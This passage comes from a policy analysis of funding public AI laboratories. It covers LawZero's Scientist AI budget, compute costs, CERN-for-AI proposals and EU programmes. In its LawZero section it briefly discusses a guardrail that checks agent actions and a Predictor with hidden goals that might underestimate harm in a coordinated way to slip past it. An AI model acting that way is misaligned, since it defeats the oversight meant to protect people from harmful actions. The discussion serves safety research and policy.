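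Wealth has also grown enormously. On paper, Brockman's stake alone could fund a frontier laboratory for more than two and a half years. But the first year now costs 27 to 67 times the $150 million of 2018, and willingness to give has not kept up with either wealth or costs. The OpenAI Foundation's commitments in 2026 are 0.6% of its assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, but this rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is legally a public charity. At 5%, it would spend over $8 billion a year, enough for a frontier laboratory's first year but not its second.

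### Donors who own AI companies

Much of the new money is in shares of the companies that a public laboratory would compete with. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares and it also controls the company, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is in Anthropic shares.

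These donors have a financial reason not to fund a rival. If the Foundation funded a public laboratory that gave away a model as good as OpenAI's, and OpenAI lost 5% of its value as a result, the Foundation would lose about $8 billion on top of its grant. It would also have to sell shares to make the grant, since OpenAI is unlikely to pay dividends soon. The public offering OpenAI is preparing would make selling easier, but heavy selling by such a large owner could push the share price down.

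A model for one science creates much less of a conflict. OpenAI doesn't lose customers if a university builds a better system for predicting how proteins fold, and such a project would fit the Foundation's existing plans for disease research. A guardrail could help OpenAI sell agents by making them safer. But a strict guardrail would block some actions that customers want, so a donor with shares in the company has a reason to prefer a lenient threshold. The laboratory would need funding terms that gave the donor no say over the threshold.

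Shares also make donors' budgets volatile. If AI shares halved, the Foundation's $167 billion would become about $83 billion. Renting chips would probably get cheaper in the same slump, which would help a laboratory that rents month by month. But a laboratory that had signed a contract for several years would still owe the old price when its donors had less to give. Donors can reduce this risk by selling shares and setting the cash aside for the laboratory before it signs.

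## LawZero: donations first, then government money

LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit developing Scientist AI, began with donations, as OpenAI did. When it needed more money, it went to governments instead of investors. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (about US$218 million), roughly six times the donations LawZero had announced. That should pay for several years of research and probably a guardrail, but it is 2% to 5% of what a frontier laboratory would cost in one year.

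### The funding record

LawZero launched in June 2025 with nearly $30 million and 15 staff. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists the donors as Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Schmidt Sciences, a charity set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy; Open Philanthropy; and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, which builds AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the money would last about 18 months, until the end of 2026, which implies spending of roughly $20 million a year.

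In August 2025, the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero (2025) announced that the grant brought its total funding to over $35 million. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) noted that LawZero did not disclose the grant's size. The rise in the total suggests about $5 million.

On 14 February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI cooperation in Munich that named LawZero's work as a possible joint project (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that on 19 February Solomon told an audience in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent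 to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. LawZero could not yet say how much money it wanted. A news summary, *Ottawa plans major investment in LawZero to support AI safety*, cites an unnamed source who put the federal sum under discussion at more than $100 million.

In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing power for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI. LawZero gave no amount, so the donation can't be added to the total.

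The two governments announced the funding on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. LawZero (2026) describes it as a commitment of "up to" C$300 million. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) gives one sum for both countries and doesn't state the split, the number of years or any conditions. If Canada's share is still above the $100 million it was discussing in February, Canada is paying at least a third.

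What the US$218 million can support depends heavily on the funding period, which is not stated. Over three years, it comes to about $73 million a year, almost four times LawZero's budget at launch. Over seven years, it comes to about $31 million a year, enough for a somewhat larger version of the present laboratory but little more.

If the governments pay the full amount, they will have supplied about 86% of all the cash LawZero has announced. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from government pressure, and that protection now depends heavily on agreements whose terms are not public. Having two government funders helps because LawZero could continue on a smaller scale if one withdrew.

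Ottawa wants more from LawZero than safety. In BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), Solomon describes the investment as a way to strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity", meaning AI that the country controls. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, argues that the country can thrive in the AI era only if Canadians trust the technology. A guardrail built in Montreal would serve both aims, and would do so better than a decade of basic research with no product, which might also test a later minister's patience.

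### Staff, offices and chips

The money will pay for computing and more researchers. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026. Sam Ramadori, its executive director, expected it to have 100 within a year and eventually well over 300. In February, Solomon had mentioned more than 200. LawZero will also open an office in Berlin.

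LawZero has a computing partnership with two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. BetaKit describes the infrastructure as dedicated, meaning LawZero would not have to share it with other users. That is valuable for training, because a long run needs the same connected chips for weeks or months. Fortin writes that only part of LawZero's computing will be in Canada. Neither report gives the number of chips, the power capacity or an opening date.

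### What uses computing in Scientist AI

LawZero needs chips to sort the training text, train the Predictor, generate explanations and check answers for harm. Sorting with a model as large as the Predictor could add about a third to the computing needed for the training run. A smaller model would need less computing but make more mistakes, some of which would do lasting damage. For example, if it labels a rumour as a direct measurement, the Predictor will treat the rumour as fact.

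Training the Predictor involves more than fitting the data, because its probabilities also have to agree with one another. Its direct answer to a question should equal the weighted average of the explanations' predictions, which was 0.69 in the earlier example of two theories of a disease. In general,

P(X) = sum over all explanations z of P(z) × P(X given z)

If the network answers 0.5 instead of 0.69 when asked directly, it has contradicted itself, and LawZero's training objective penalises the contradiction. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that a predictor that violates this rule will give different answers depending on how the question is broken up. It cites earlier research in which language models violated even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one. Enforcing such rules takes extra computation, since each training example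 can involve many related statements.

Using the Explainer increases the compute needed for each answer after training. The Predictor can answer directly, with one pass through the network, or average over explanations that the Explainer proposes. For each explanation, the Predictor has to estimate how likely the explanation is and how likely the answer would be if the explanation were true. With 20 explanations, that is 40 estimates, plus the compute needed to write the explanations. Halving the random error in the average takes four times as many explanations.

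The harm check then requires two more probabilities. If the system calculated all three by averaging over 20 explanations, one question would need 120 estimates. LawZero could save money by answering routine questions directly and using the slow method only for difficult or dangerous ones.

Too little computing would also weaken the safety case. The safety argument by Bengio and colleagues addresses the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals, but excludes harm from honest mistakes it makes for lack of data or computing. An underfunded Scientist AI used by a hospital could therefore rate a dangerous command as safe, even if it had no hidden goals.

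### From scratch or from an open-weight model

LawZero will probably work with existing models first and build its own later. Patriquin reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for other companies' models, and that it will not build a language model from scratch in the short term. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, expects to work with companies such as Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, to build LawZero's methods into their systems. She thinks LawZero might eventually produce an entirely new model.

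Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and financial information, said in a 2026 technical report that many kinds of institution can reach frontier performance by training open-weight models further. Its method, continual learning, goes well beyond light fine-tuning and uses the later stages of modern training to give the model new knowledge and skills. If this method works as well for predicting harm as for a company's own tasks, LawZero could have a capable guardrail long before it could afford a frontier-scale Predictor.

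But LawZero's mathematical guarantee depends on where training starts. Bengio and colleagues group all the Predictors that training might produce by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. They then ask how many in each group are dangerous, meaning they would probably cause serious harm even with the guardrail checking their answers. A Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to get past the guardrail. Such coordination should be very rare in networks that start from random numbers, and LawZero's training never rewards it.

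As a rough illustration, suppose a disaster requires wrong answers to 30 questions, and each answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong in the necessary way. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 occur is 1 in 10^30. A network with a hidden goal could get all 30 wrong together, so this calculation would not apply to it.

An open-weight model starts with trained weights instead of random numbers, and in most cases its developer has already put it through both stages of training that Bengio suspects of creating hidden goals. Further training on LawZero's objective might remove those goals, but the proof gives no reason to expect that. Trust in a guardrail built this way would have to come from tests, as with any other AI product.

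### Results so far

LawZero does not appear to have published a trained Predictor of any size, so there are no scores to compare with other systems. Its main papers are theoretical. In a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of a dangerous Predictor, but the bound depends on assumptions about training that nobody has yet tested on a full system. The numbers in LawZero's explanations, such as the 5% chance of rain in Montreal, are made up for illustration.

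This is not very surprising for a laboratory that is 18 months old and started with 15 people. But it means Canada and Germany are funding LawZero on the strength of an idea and Bengio's reputation, much as OpenAI's first donors relied on the reputations of its founders. They could learn a lot from a relatively cheap experiment. LawZero could train two models of about 10 billion parameters on the same text, one in the ordinary way and one as a Predictor, and compare their calibration, consistency and ability to spot harmful actions. Each final run would cost about $170,000, not counting the cost of sorting the text.

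### What C$300 million would buy

In December 2025, C$92 million was worth US$66.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Funds Quantum Firms to Keep Them From Flocking to US* (2025). At that rate, C$300 million is US$218 million.

Suppose half of this, or $109 million, goes to computing. The rest could employ an average of 180 people for three years at $200,000 per person per year, including offices and other overheads. The even split and the cost per person are guesses, but they fit LawZero's hiring plans.

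A recent contract gives a price for the chips. The Datatech Times' *Alpha Compute signs $81.7m GPU lease for Missouri B300 cluster* (2026) reports a four-year lease of 592 B300s, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100:

$81.7 million ÷ (592 chips × 35,040 hours) = $3.94 per chip-hour

At that price, $109 million rents about 28 million B300-hours. The chip peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation it does about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The total is roughly 9 × 10^25 FLOP. At $2 an hour, the same money would rent about 54 million H100-hours, or about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the choice of chip makes little difference.

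The table shows how the result changes with the share spent on computing. The last column compares it with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Share spent on computing | US$ million | B300-hours (million) | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65 | 17 | 5 × 10^25 | 11% |
| 50% | 109 | 28 | 9 × 10^25 | 18% |
| 70% | 152 | 39 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 25% |
| 100% | 218 | 55 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 36% |

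Even if LawZero spent all its money on one training run, it could buy only about a third of the computing that xAI used for Grok 4.

A real laboratory also has to run experiments. In the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs took between 10% and 23% of R&D computing. If LawZero spent half of the grant on computing and divided that computing similarly, its final run would get 0.9 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is between half and all of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and 2% to 4% of what xAI used for Grok 4. A run of 10^25 FLOP could train a model with 200 billion parameters on about 8 trillion tokens.

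Spread evenly over three years, 28 million hours would keep about 1,050 B300s running continuously. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy all of them for four months, delaying the experiments. If LawZero made that run in late 2028, and frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the run would use about a thousandth of the computing in the largest runs at that time.

LawZero might get more compute than estimated here, since Nvidia's donation would add to the total and rental prices may fall. It could also get less, because new training methods usually run inefficiently at first. At 20% utilisation, the same money would buy half as many FLOP.

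The same 9 × 10^25 FLOP would go much further on small models. It would be enough for 750 training runs of the 10-billion-parameter model that Bengio wants to start with. For the next year or two, LawZero is more likely to run short of researchers and working methods than of chips.

### Canada's other spending on AI computing

LawZero is one of several Canadian organisations and programmes that receive public money for AI computing. In March 2025, the Canadian government finalised a contribution of up to C$240 million to a C$725 million computing project at Cohere (Government of Canada, 2025). It also described plans for a public supercomputer, upgrades to existing public systems, and a fund that helps businesses pay for computing. By 2026, the supercomputer's budget had grown from C$705 million to a seven-year total of C$890 million, according to Torys (2026), a Canadian law firm.

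| Recipient or programme | Maximum public money | In US$ million |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | C$300 million, including Germany's share | 218 |
| Cohere | C$240 million | 174 |
| Public supercomputer | C$890 million | 646 |
| AI Compute Access Fund | C$300 million | 218 |
| Upgrades to existing public systems | C$200 million | 145 |

Cohere may get as much money from Ottawa as LawZero does, or more, depending on Germany's share. But public money covers only a third of Cohere's project, and the company can raise the rest because it sells products and is valued at US$6.8 billion. LawZero has no shares to offer, so each public dollar brings in less private money. Canada is also funding both a company that sells AI agents and a laboratory that wants to keep agents under control. The two policies can work together if Cohere adopts LawZero's guardrail, as Saine hopes it will.

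The supercomputer's budget is three times LawZero's commitment and has to cover design, construction and operation. If Canada spent all of it renting B300s at $3.94 an hour, it would get about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for one training run of Grok 4's size in seven years. Many research groups will share the machine, and it won't be ready soon. Torys gave 1 June 2026 as the deadline for applications to build it, and companies could take part only as partners in a consortium.

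LawZero would therefore gain little by waiting for the public machine. It could use some time there for experiments or sorting text, both of which it can split into small jobs. The arrangement with Hypertec and 5C suits a long training run better.

### How LawZero measures up to the four goals

LawZero can't match the strongest general models on its present budget. A frontier laboratory spending $4 billion to $10 billion a year would spend US$218 million in one to three weeks.

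LawZero also can't afford to stay within two years of the frontier if it trains from scratch. That would cost roughly $270 million to $630 million in the first year, more than both governments have committed in total. LawZero could get that close only by using an open-weight model, which would mean giving up its mathematical guarantee.

A guardrail is the most realistic of the goals. Training an open-weight model with 100 billion parameters on another 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, or about 19,000 B300-hours, and costs around $73,000. Even if LawZero needed a thousand such runs to find a method that worked, the chips would cost $73 million.

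Running the guardrail would cost far more than building it. Suppose the same model reads 10,000 tokens about each action an agent proposes and makes two estimates of harm. Reading takes about two operations per parameter per token, so each check needs 4 × 10^15 FLOP, which takes about 4.4 seconds on one B300 and costs half a cent. Checking a billion actions a day would cost nearly $5 million a day and use up the whole C$300 million in about six weeks. The companies that run the agents would have to pay for the checks, either by buying them from LawZero or by running the guardrail on their own chips.

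LawZero already talks about products it could sell, and Patriquin cites a forecast that the market for AI trust, risk and security tools will reach $21 billion a year by 2035. Sales could make the laboratory less dependent on two governments. But its customers would be the agent companies, which have a reason to prefer a lenient guardrail. Ramadori said that LawZero would celebrate if other models became so safe that nobody bought its product. That attitude will be harder to maintain if 300 people's salaries depend on sales instead of government funding.

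LawZero could also afford the computing power to lead in a particular science. It will probably have far more than DeepMind used to train AlphaFold 2. But it has no plan to specialise in one field, and most of its work goes into a general method. LawZero mentioned drug discovery as one possible use of Scientist AI when it announced the Gates grant. To lead in drug discovery, it would need a partner with good experimental records and people who understand the biology.

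## The CERN for AI proposals

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets some 25 countries share machines that none of them would build alone. A "CERN for AI" would let countries share a large AI laboratory in the same way. In the most detailed version, European governments and their partners would spend €30–35 billion over three years, more than 150 times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. That would still pay for a larger training run than any company is known to have made, though this may remain true for only about a year. Nobody has funded the plan, and the European Commission has instead started a €107 million pilot.

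### How the idea developed

In 2017, Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, proposed an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN. He thought university groups were too small for the hardest problems and companies too interested in their own products. In 2018, European researchers founded CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories, and asked for a large central facility, which they also compared to CERN. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by Reddel and Pataki, describes the earlier proposals as narrowly about AI in science and academia.

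Concern about AI safety led Bengio to propose, in 2023, a network of nonprofit laboratories, governed by several countries, that would develop defences against dangerous AI. He wanted several laboratories so that a single failure, or misuse by one government, would not ruin the whole effort. LawZero is a small start on this, with one laboratory and two governments involved.

In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen's programme for a second term as president of the European Commission promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". Juijn, Pataki and colleagues took up that promise in *CERN for AI* and estimated what it might cost. They wrote for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank.

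### Three designs with one name

People use "CERN for AI" for three kinds of institution with very different budgets. A frontier laboratory trains its own general models, so it needs one very large cluster for months at a time. A safety laboratory studies how models work and fail, and can do much of this work on open-weight models that somebody else paid to train. A shared computing facility owns chips and lets outside scientists apply for time on them.

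The shared facility is closest to the real CERN, which runs the accelerators while physicists from hundreds of universities run the experiments. A shared facility is a poor way to reach the frontier because it divides its chips among many users. In 2024, according to Juijn and colleagues, the eight supercomputers of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, had about 32,000 AI chips, most of them old. If 100 research groups had shared these equally, each would have had 320. Even 320 H100s running for 100 days would do only about a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4.

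Any CERN for AI could also build agents. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), CFG's later blueprint, includes research on systems with mathematical limits on what they can do, which would suit Scientist AI. But its examples include laboratory robots and a system that manages Europe's power grid by controlling millions of devices. Governments that wanted a non-agentic laboratory would have to write that restriction into its founding agreement.

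### What €31.5 billion would buy

CFG's plan calls for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two B200 AI chips. They would be housed on one to five campuses linked by fast connections, and most researchers would work at a separate hub in a city. The table compares CFG's published costs for the first three years with the costs that follow from its assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Recalculated (€ billion) | Published (€ billion) |
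|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 | 13.0 | 13 |
| Connections between chips | 43% of the price of the superchips | 5.6 | 5 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Electricity | 7 cents per kilowatt-hour | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Other operations | fixed sum | 1.0 | 1 |
| Total (before rounding) | | 31.5 | 31.5 |

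The electricity figure assumes that the chips are busy 80% of the time and that cooling and other equipment add 25%. These two adjustments cancel, so the average load is still 470 megawatts:

470,000 kW × 26,280 hours × €0.07 = about €0.9 billion

CFG's published figure for electricity is about €0.6 billion too high on its own assumptions, and its figure for connections is too low by about the same amount, so the total is right.

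The plan's assumption of 2.35 kilowatts per superchip looks too optimistic, because Nvidia's standard rack of 36 superchips draws about 120 kilowatts, or 3.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, the plan would need some 670 megawatts and its total cost would rise to about €34.7 billion, which is still within CFG's range.

The computing cost is also plausible compared with renting. Without staff, the plan costs €27 billion, or about $31 billion. Over three years, 400,000 B200s provide 10.5 billion chip-hours at about $2.95 each, even if the chips are worthless afterwards. The recent Missouri lease for slightly newer chips came to $3.94 per chip-hour. Juijn and colleagues add that the members could rent out the cluster if the research failed. This would probably recover a fair amount, since Nvidia's H100s, launched in 2022, still rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

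### Would it still match the leading companies?

CFG wanted the laboratory to be competitive by 2026. At 40% utilisation, a B200 does roughly 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so all 400,000 running for 100 days would do

400,000 × 2,400 hours × 3.2 × 10^18 = about 3 × 10^27 FLOP

This is six times the computing used in Grok 4's training run, the largest known. A single campus with a fifth of the chips could do slightly more computing than that run used.

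The plan would have matched the largest publicly known training runs in 2026, but not for long. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's size in July 2026, they will pass 3 × 10^27 FLOP in about 13 months. Juijn and colleagues expected that a cluster planned for 2028 to 2030 could train models with 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP, at least 30 times what their proposed cluster could do in 100 days. A government that approved the plan today would need a year or more to build the campuses, so the project would probably be behind when it opened.

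Spending under the plan would average €10.5 billion ($12 billion) a year. OpenAI will probably spend about twice that on R&D computing alone in 2026.

CFG did not want to use all the chips for one model. Juijn and colleagues want three to ten programmes that pursue neglected approaches to trustworthy AI. They argue that Europe should not try to beat American companies by using the same method, because the companies have more experience and better infrastructure. Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least a quarter of all resources for basic research.

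If Scientist AI were one of five equal programmes under this division of the budget, it would get €6.3 billion over three years, about 33 times the Canadian and German commitment and the equivalent of one campus. That is enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's, with more than two years of computing left for experiments. This is the first plan considered so far that could pay for a Scientist AI at frontier scale by 2025 standards.

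### Where the money would come from

CFG's plan would take more than three-quarters of Horizon Europe's yearly budget, and Juijn and colleagues say it is unrealistic to move that much existing EU money. They suggest that member states borrow together, as they did to raise more than €700 billion during the pandemic, or that the Commission, governments and companies each contribute. Countries that host a campus could pay for more of its infrastructure.

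Because loans have to be repaid, Juijn and colleagues want the laboratory to pay for itself eventually. Petropoulos and colleagues list three sources of income: licensing its models, company funding for particular programmes in return for some of the intellectual property, and renting out spare chips. All three would push the laboratory towards what companies want to buy, which in 2026 is mostly agents. Public money that doesn't have to be repaid would protect a non-agentic programme much better.

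The first €35 billion also would not last. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years. They want long-term commitments like those at CERN, where members had to commit for at least seven years.

### Programme directors, members and legal form

CFG would model its research programmes on those of ARPA, the American defence research agency (now DARPA) that built the forerunner of the internet. ARPA hires ambitious programme directors and lets them decide whom to fund. In CFG's version, a new director spends three months refining a plan with independent experts. If the laboratory's leaders approve it, the director gets wide freedom over hiring and grants for five to seven years. Petropoulos and colleagues would accept success in only 10% of programmes, because a few large successes could justify the rest.

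Some directors would fund universities and companies across Europe. Others would lead teams inside the laboratory, which suits large training runs and sensitive work. Scientist AI would need an in-house team to train the Predictor, while outside groups could work on problems such as contextualization.

The founding members would be the EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Each would appoint a political representative to a board. Votes would be partly weighted by contribution, and major decisions would need a supermajority. An executive director would control daily work. Other countries could join as partial members but would have access only to less sensitive research.

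Petropoulos and colleagues recommend making the institution a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU legal body allowed under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It can take public and private money, admit countries outside the EU and set its own pay. The Good Lobby, a nonprofit that CFG hired to compare six existing institutions, found this form the best fit. A new intergovernmental treaty, such as the one behind CERN, would take years to negotiate.

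EuroHPC, a Joint Undertaking, opened ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it missed its recruitment target and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023, whereas CFG's laboratory needs 3,000. EuroHPC attributed the shortfall to having few administrative staff and difficulty finding rare specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues trace its administrative problems to unclear governance, and also warn against copying the restrictive employment rules it adopted voluntarily. A new body could avoid those rules, but its member governments would have to accept that some of its engineers earn far more than government ministers.

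### Two plans with the United States in charge

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes merging the leading projects instead of starting another. Companies and governments would first build secure chips and data centres together, then do joint safety research and agree on rules for going further. Next, they would combine their computing and methods to build AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would distribute its benefits around the world.

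Companies could limit their risk by joining a merged project in stages. One could commit 1% of its computing, a second could match it, and the first could then raise its share to 3%. Each could also make its commitment conditional on enough others joining. If the merged project had a large lead, it could slow down when its safety research fell behind, which is hard for a company with several close rivals.

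Brundage's plan would need less new public money than CFG's, because the companies already own or rent the chips. But the companies would be hard to persuade, because OpenAI and Anthropic have investors who expect large profits, and Brundage leaves open how the partners would divide the income. Brundage also suspects the companies would need special permission under competition law.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading companies. The members would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance because other buyers would already have taken the current one. If the pilot worked, they would build larger clusters and gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership.

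In this partnership, allies would share the cost, but the computing clusters would be in the United States and the US government would make the final decisions. Belfield ranks the partnership against a company project and a purely national one on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and the low rank for feasibility probably matters most.

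Neither plan is to build non-agentic AI. Brundage expects the merged project to outperform any human organisation at any well-specified task that people can do on a computer, which describes a very capable agent. The partners could still introduce Scientist AI during the joint safety research, as a guardrail for whatever they build next.

### How far the comparison with CERN holds

The comparison with CERN works best for cost. Belfield points out that accelerators became too expensive first for single research groups, then for universities, and then for small countries. Frontier training runs have followed the same path. But CERN's members can share a collider more easily than they could share a computing cluster. The same beams serve several experiments at once, whereas chip time used by one team is unavailable to the others, so thirty governments with different ideas about AI would have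 to choose between them.

CERN also has no commercial rival. No company builds giant colliders, so physicists who want the highest energies go to Geneva, and Juijn and colleagues put CERN's share of the leading particle physicists at about 70%. AI researchers, by contrast, can join companies that offer them shares worth millions. Taxpayers may also wonder why they should pay for a chatbot they can already buy. A laboratory building non-agentic AI would face less commercial competition, because no company is building a frontier-scale Scientist AI, and researchers who wanted to work on one would have few other places to go.

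The comparison with CERN is weakest on hardware. Physicists will use the Large Hadron Collider for over thirty years, while the chips in CFG's proposal might last four. CERN's engineers also design machines that nobody else has, whereas an AI laboratory would buy the same chips as its rivals, and probably later.

CERN publishes its results, but a frontier AI laboratory might have to keep its best models secret. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the laboratory release early models openly, then license more dangerous ones to approved companies, and finally run the most dangerous ones on its own computers and let customers send questions. Scientist AI might have to skip the open stage because its guardrail is code around the Predictor, and anyone who downloaded the weights could remove that code or build an agent around the model. The laboratory could still publish its papers, its test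 results and perhaps its sorted training data.

### Objections and replies

Many people expect an international AI project to be slow. Brundage admits that it could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and suggests leaving to companies whatever they do better and planning in advance how to close the project if it fails. CFG relies on a strong executive director and a ban on extra layers of management. These would speed up daily work, but the longest delays would probably come from governments negotiating over sites and budgets, which no director controls. If the computing power used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, a six-month dispute would more than halve a planned cluster's power relative to those runs.

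Governments may also insist that the money they contribute return to their countries as contracts. CFG uses the European Space Agency as its model for separating political strategy from management, but the agency is also the best-known example of this problem, since it spends money in each country roughly in proportion to what that country pays in. EU programmes tend to spread money across countries in a similar way. Juijn and colleagues describe one in which 16 countries share less than €100 million to train models in their own languages.

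Splitting the chips would do the most damage. Belfield cites an experiment in which spreading the training of a small model over distant sites made it 1.7 to 2.3 times slower. If training took twice as long, 200,000 scattered superchips would do the work of 100,000 on connected campuses. CFG proposes concentrating the hardware and spreading the research grants, so that countries without a campus still get something. This is a sensible compromise, though the grants are much smaller than the construction contracts.

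Security becomes harder as more countries join. RAND, an American research organisation, rates security from level 1, which protects against amateurs, to level 5, which protects against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Juijn and colleagues propose levels 3 to 4 for sensitive work and expect to need level 5 as the models become more valuable. Belfield writes that the highest levels at many government sites involve windowless rooms, a ban on personal phones, intrusive background checks and sometimes a citizenship requirement. Those rules would drive away many of the researchers a multinational laboratory needs. Belfield replies that the United States and its closest allies already share very sensitive intelligence. This precedent is more relevant to a small group of allies than to a body with over 30 member governments.

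The most serious objection for supporters of non-agentic AI is that a public laboratory would add another competitor to the race. CFG replies that the laboratory's researchers would pursue approaches the companies neglect. But Juijn and colleagues also warn that this may be Europe's last chance to catch up, and they want products that compete with American ones. A laboratory with that goal would face the same pressure to hurry as its competitors.

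Brundage's and Belfield's proposals would avoid adding to the race by reducing the number of projects, but they would concentrate power in the one that remains. Brundage would give many countries a say and let randomly chosen people make some decisions. A laboratory that trained only predictors would add less to the race than the one CFG proposes, since it would not sell rival agents, but its methods could still help the companies build better agents.

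### The Commission's pilot

The European Commission announced the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, as a first step towards the research council von der Leyen had promised. The *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, urged the Commission to make RAISE the research half of a CERN for AI. It called for RAISE to be an independent Joint Undertaking with a central hub and its own teams, and to become the main user of the public share of computing in the AI gigafactories, the much larger data centres that the EU plans to co-fund.

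The Commission chose a far smaller project, the RAISE pilot, which it launched in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe. RAISE is a virtual institute that links existing laboratories. Its funding is 0.3% of CFG's proposed budget and a little over half of what Canada and Germany promised LawZero. If RAISE spent all of it on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it could buy about 17% of the computing used to train Grok 4.

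RAISE has two aims: improving AI itself and helping scientists use it. With €107 million, the second is far more realistic. That would pay for many models the size of AlphaFold, which Petropoulos and colleagues give as an example of a specialised system worth building. CFG's researchers are sceptical of specialised systems, because general models already do better than many of them at finding software bugs, translating and diagnosing illness.

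### Should the middle powers pool their money?

In 2026 the argument spread beyond Europe to the "middle powers", countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the UK that are rich but much weaker in AI than the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match either country alone, but that by cooperating they can keep some freedom of choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls on the UK to help bring them together. Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) considers four possible futures.

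Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

Money is not the main obstacle. The founding members in CFG's plan have a combined GDP of roughly $28 trillion, so $12 billion a year is about 0.04% of it. A group of middle powers could also keep some freedom of choice for much less than it would cost to match the frontier. They could follow two years behind it, or jointly pay for a guardrail, as Canada and Germany have begun to do.

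Dependence on American chips is harder to fix. About 40% of CFG's budget would go on superchips from Nvidia, and the US government already restricts which countries may buy Nvidia's best products. Juijn and colleagues warn against renting from foreign cloud companies because it would make Europe dependent on those companies. Buying the chips reduces that risk, since nobody can easily take them back, but the laboratory would need new ones within about four years.

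The middle powers have some leverage over the United States. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips. Belfield thinks these countries could join Canada, France and the UK in a credible project without the United States, or at least threaten to, to get better terms in an American one. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection against China, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could replace it.

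## Europe's gigafactories and the European Future AI Initiative

In 2026 Europe started two programmes that each provide part of a CERN for AI, but it has not built a full one. The AI gigafactories are very large data centres that companies will build and run, with governments as guaranteed customers. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a nonprofit laboratory that seven countries and the European Commission launched on 2 December. A whole gigafactory could repeat Grok 4's training run, the largest known, in about two months, but under the current plan governments would control only about a third of its computing time. EFAI would need more than three and a half years for the same run with the computing power its founders plan to provide.

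### Why Europe's existing supercomputers don't train frontier models

EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, has spread its money over many "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with chips and support staff for AI. EUbusiness puts the cost of the first ones at €1.5 billion, half of it from the EU. The hosts include Barcelona, Bologna, Stuttgart and Kajaani in Finland. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, counted 19 AI factories by July 2026.

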